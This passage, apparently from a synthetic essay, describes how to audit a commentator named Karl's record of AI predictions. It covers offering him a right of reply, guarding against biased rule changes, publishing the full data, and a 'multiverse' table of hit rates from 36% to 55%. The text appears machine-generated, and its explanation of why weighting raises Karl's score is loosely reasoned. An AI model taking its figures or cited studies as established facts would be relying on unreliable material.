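The BBC's *Guidance* on the right of reply says journalists should tell the person what the allegations are, what kind of programme or article will contain them, when and where it will appear, and when to reply by. It doesn't require journalists to hand over their evidence, but Karl's auditor has no reason to withhold Karl's own words. The auditor can send him all 70 claims in context, the reasons for discarding 25 of them, and the resolution rules for the other 45, and give him three weeks to answer.

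Karl might object that a quotation leaves out a condition he stated, that a rule doesn't match what he meant, or that the auditor has merged two claims. If he publicly withdrew a prediction before its deadline, the auditor should still score it, but record the date of the withdrawal beside the verdict.

Karl knows how his predictions turned out, even if the raters haven't graded them yet, so he will naturally argue for lenient rules on the ones that failed. The auditor should accept a new reading of a prediction only if Karl can support it with something he published before the outcome, and should leave that decision to someone who hasn't looked up the outcome. One of Karl's critics should get the same package and the same three weeks, since otherwise nearly all the corrections would favour Karl.

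Suppose Karl contests nine rules, and the auditor accepts his version of five. Laura and Mike can grade the other four claims under both versions. If Karl's versions would turn two misses into hits, the auditor reports that he would have scored 16 out of 33 with them.

Karl may also ignore the invitation. Gelman (2014), writing about scientific replication, argues that critics should be encouraged, but not required, to work with the people they criticize. The same rule makes sense here, because if the audit required Karl's cooperation, he could block it by not replying. The auditor can publish without him, give the date of the invitation, and add any later reply.

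### What to publish

A reader commenting on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked for "a big database of the exact wording", or at least a large random sample. Karl's auditor can provide this in one spreadsheet, with a row for each of the 180 statements. The spreadsheet should show which claim each statement belongs to and, for each claim, the resolution rule, the evidence, and every rater's original verdict. Readers need the original verdicts to recalculate kappa and see how much depended on Nina.

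The auditor should also publish the dated rules, the list of sampled posts, the log of raters' questions, and Karl's objections with the answers. Laura, Mike and Nina should declare their interests, as Luu did in his audit of Zitron. Psychologists rarely do anything similar. Only one of the 200 articles that Conry-Murray and colleagues examined described the researchers' own backgrounds.

The audit should also report any departure from its rules. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that nine pilot documents were not recoded as promised, for lack of time and money. If Karl had deleted two of the sampled posts and the auditor had drawn replacements, readers would need to know, because people sometimes delete their worst predictions.

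Publishing everything lets readers change a rule they dislike and recalculate the score. It doesn't make the rules good, because researchers can be completely open about weak research, as Grant and colleagues point out. Grant and colleagues also recommend "multiverse" studies, which repeat an analysis under several reasonable sets of choices. For Karl, the results would look like this:

| Choice | True | Resolved | Hit rate |
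|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 14 | 33 | 42% |
| All six split verdicts count as false | 12 | 33 | 36% |
| All six split verdicts count as true | 18 | 33 | 55% |
| Three near misses count as true | 17 | 33 | 52% |
| Karl's version of the four disputed rules | 16 | 33 | 48% |
| Discarded claims included, on a generous reading | 23 | 47 | 49% |
| Repeated claims given less weight | 10.8 | 22.6 | 48% |

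The last row corrects for the fact that repeated claims were more likely to enter the sample. Twenty of the 33 claims appeared in only one of the 300 posts, and ten of those came true. The other 13 appeared in at least ten posts each, and four came true. Each of the 13 was about five times as likely to be in the sample as a claim that appeared once, so the auditor gives it a fifth of the weight. The weighted total is 10.8 true (10 + 4 × 0.2) out of 22.6 (20 + 13 × 0.2). Karl does a little better by this measure because he tends to repeat the claims he gets wrong.

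All seven scores fall between 36% and 55%, a narrower range than the Wilson interval of 27% to 59%. Karl's critics and fans would therefore learn more by grading another 60 posts than by arguing about the split verdicts and near misses.
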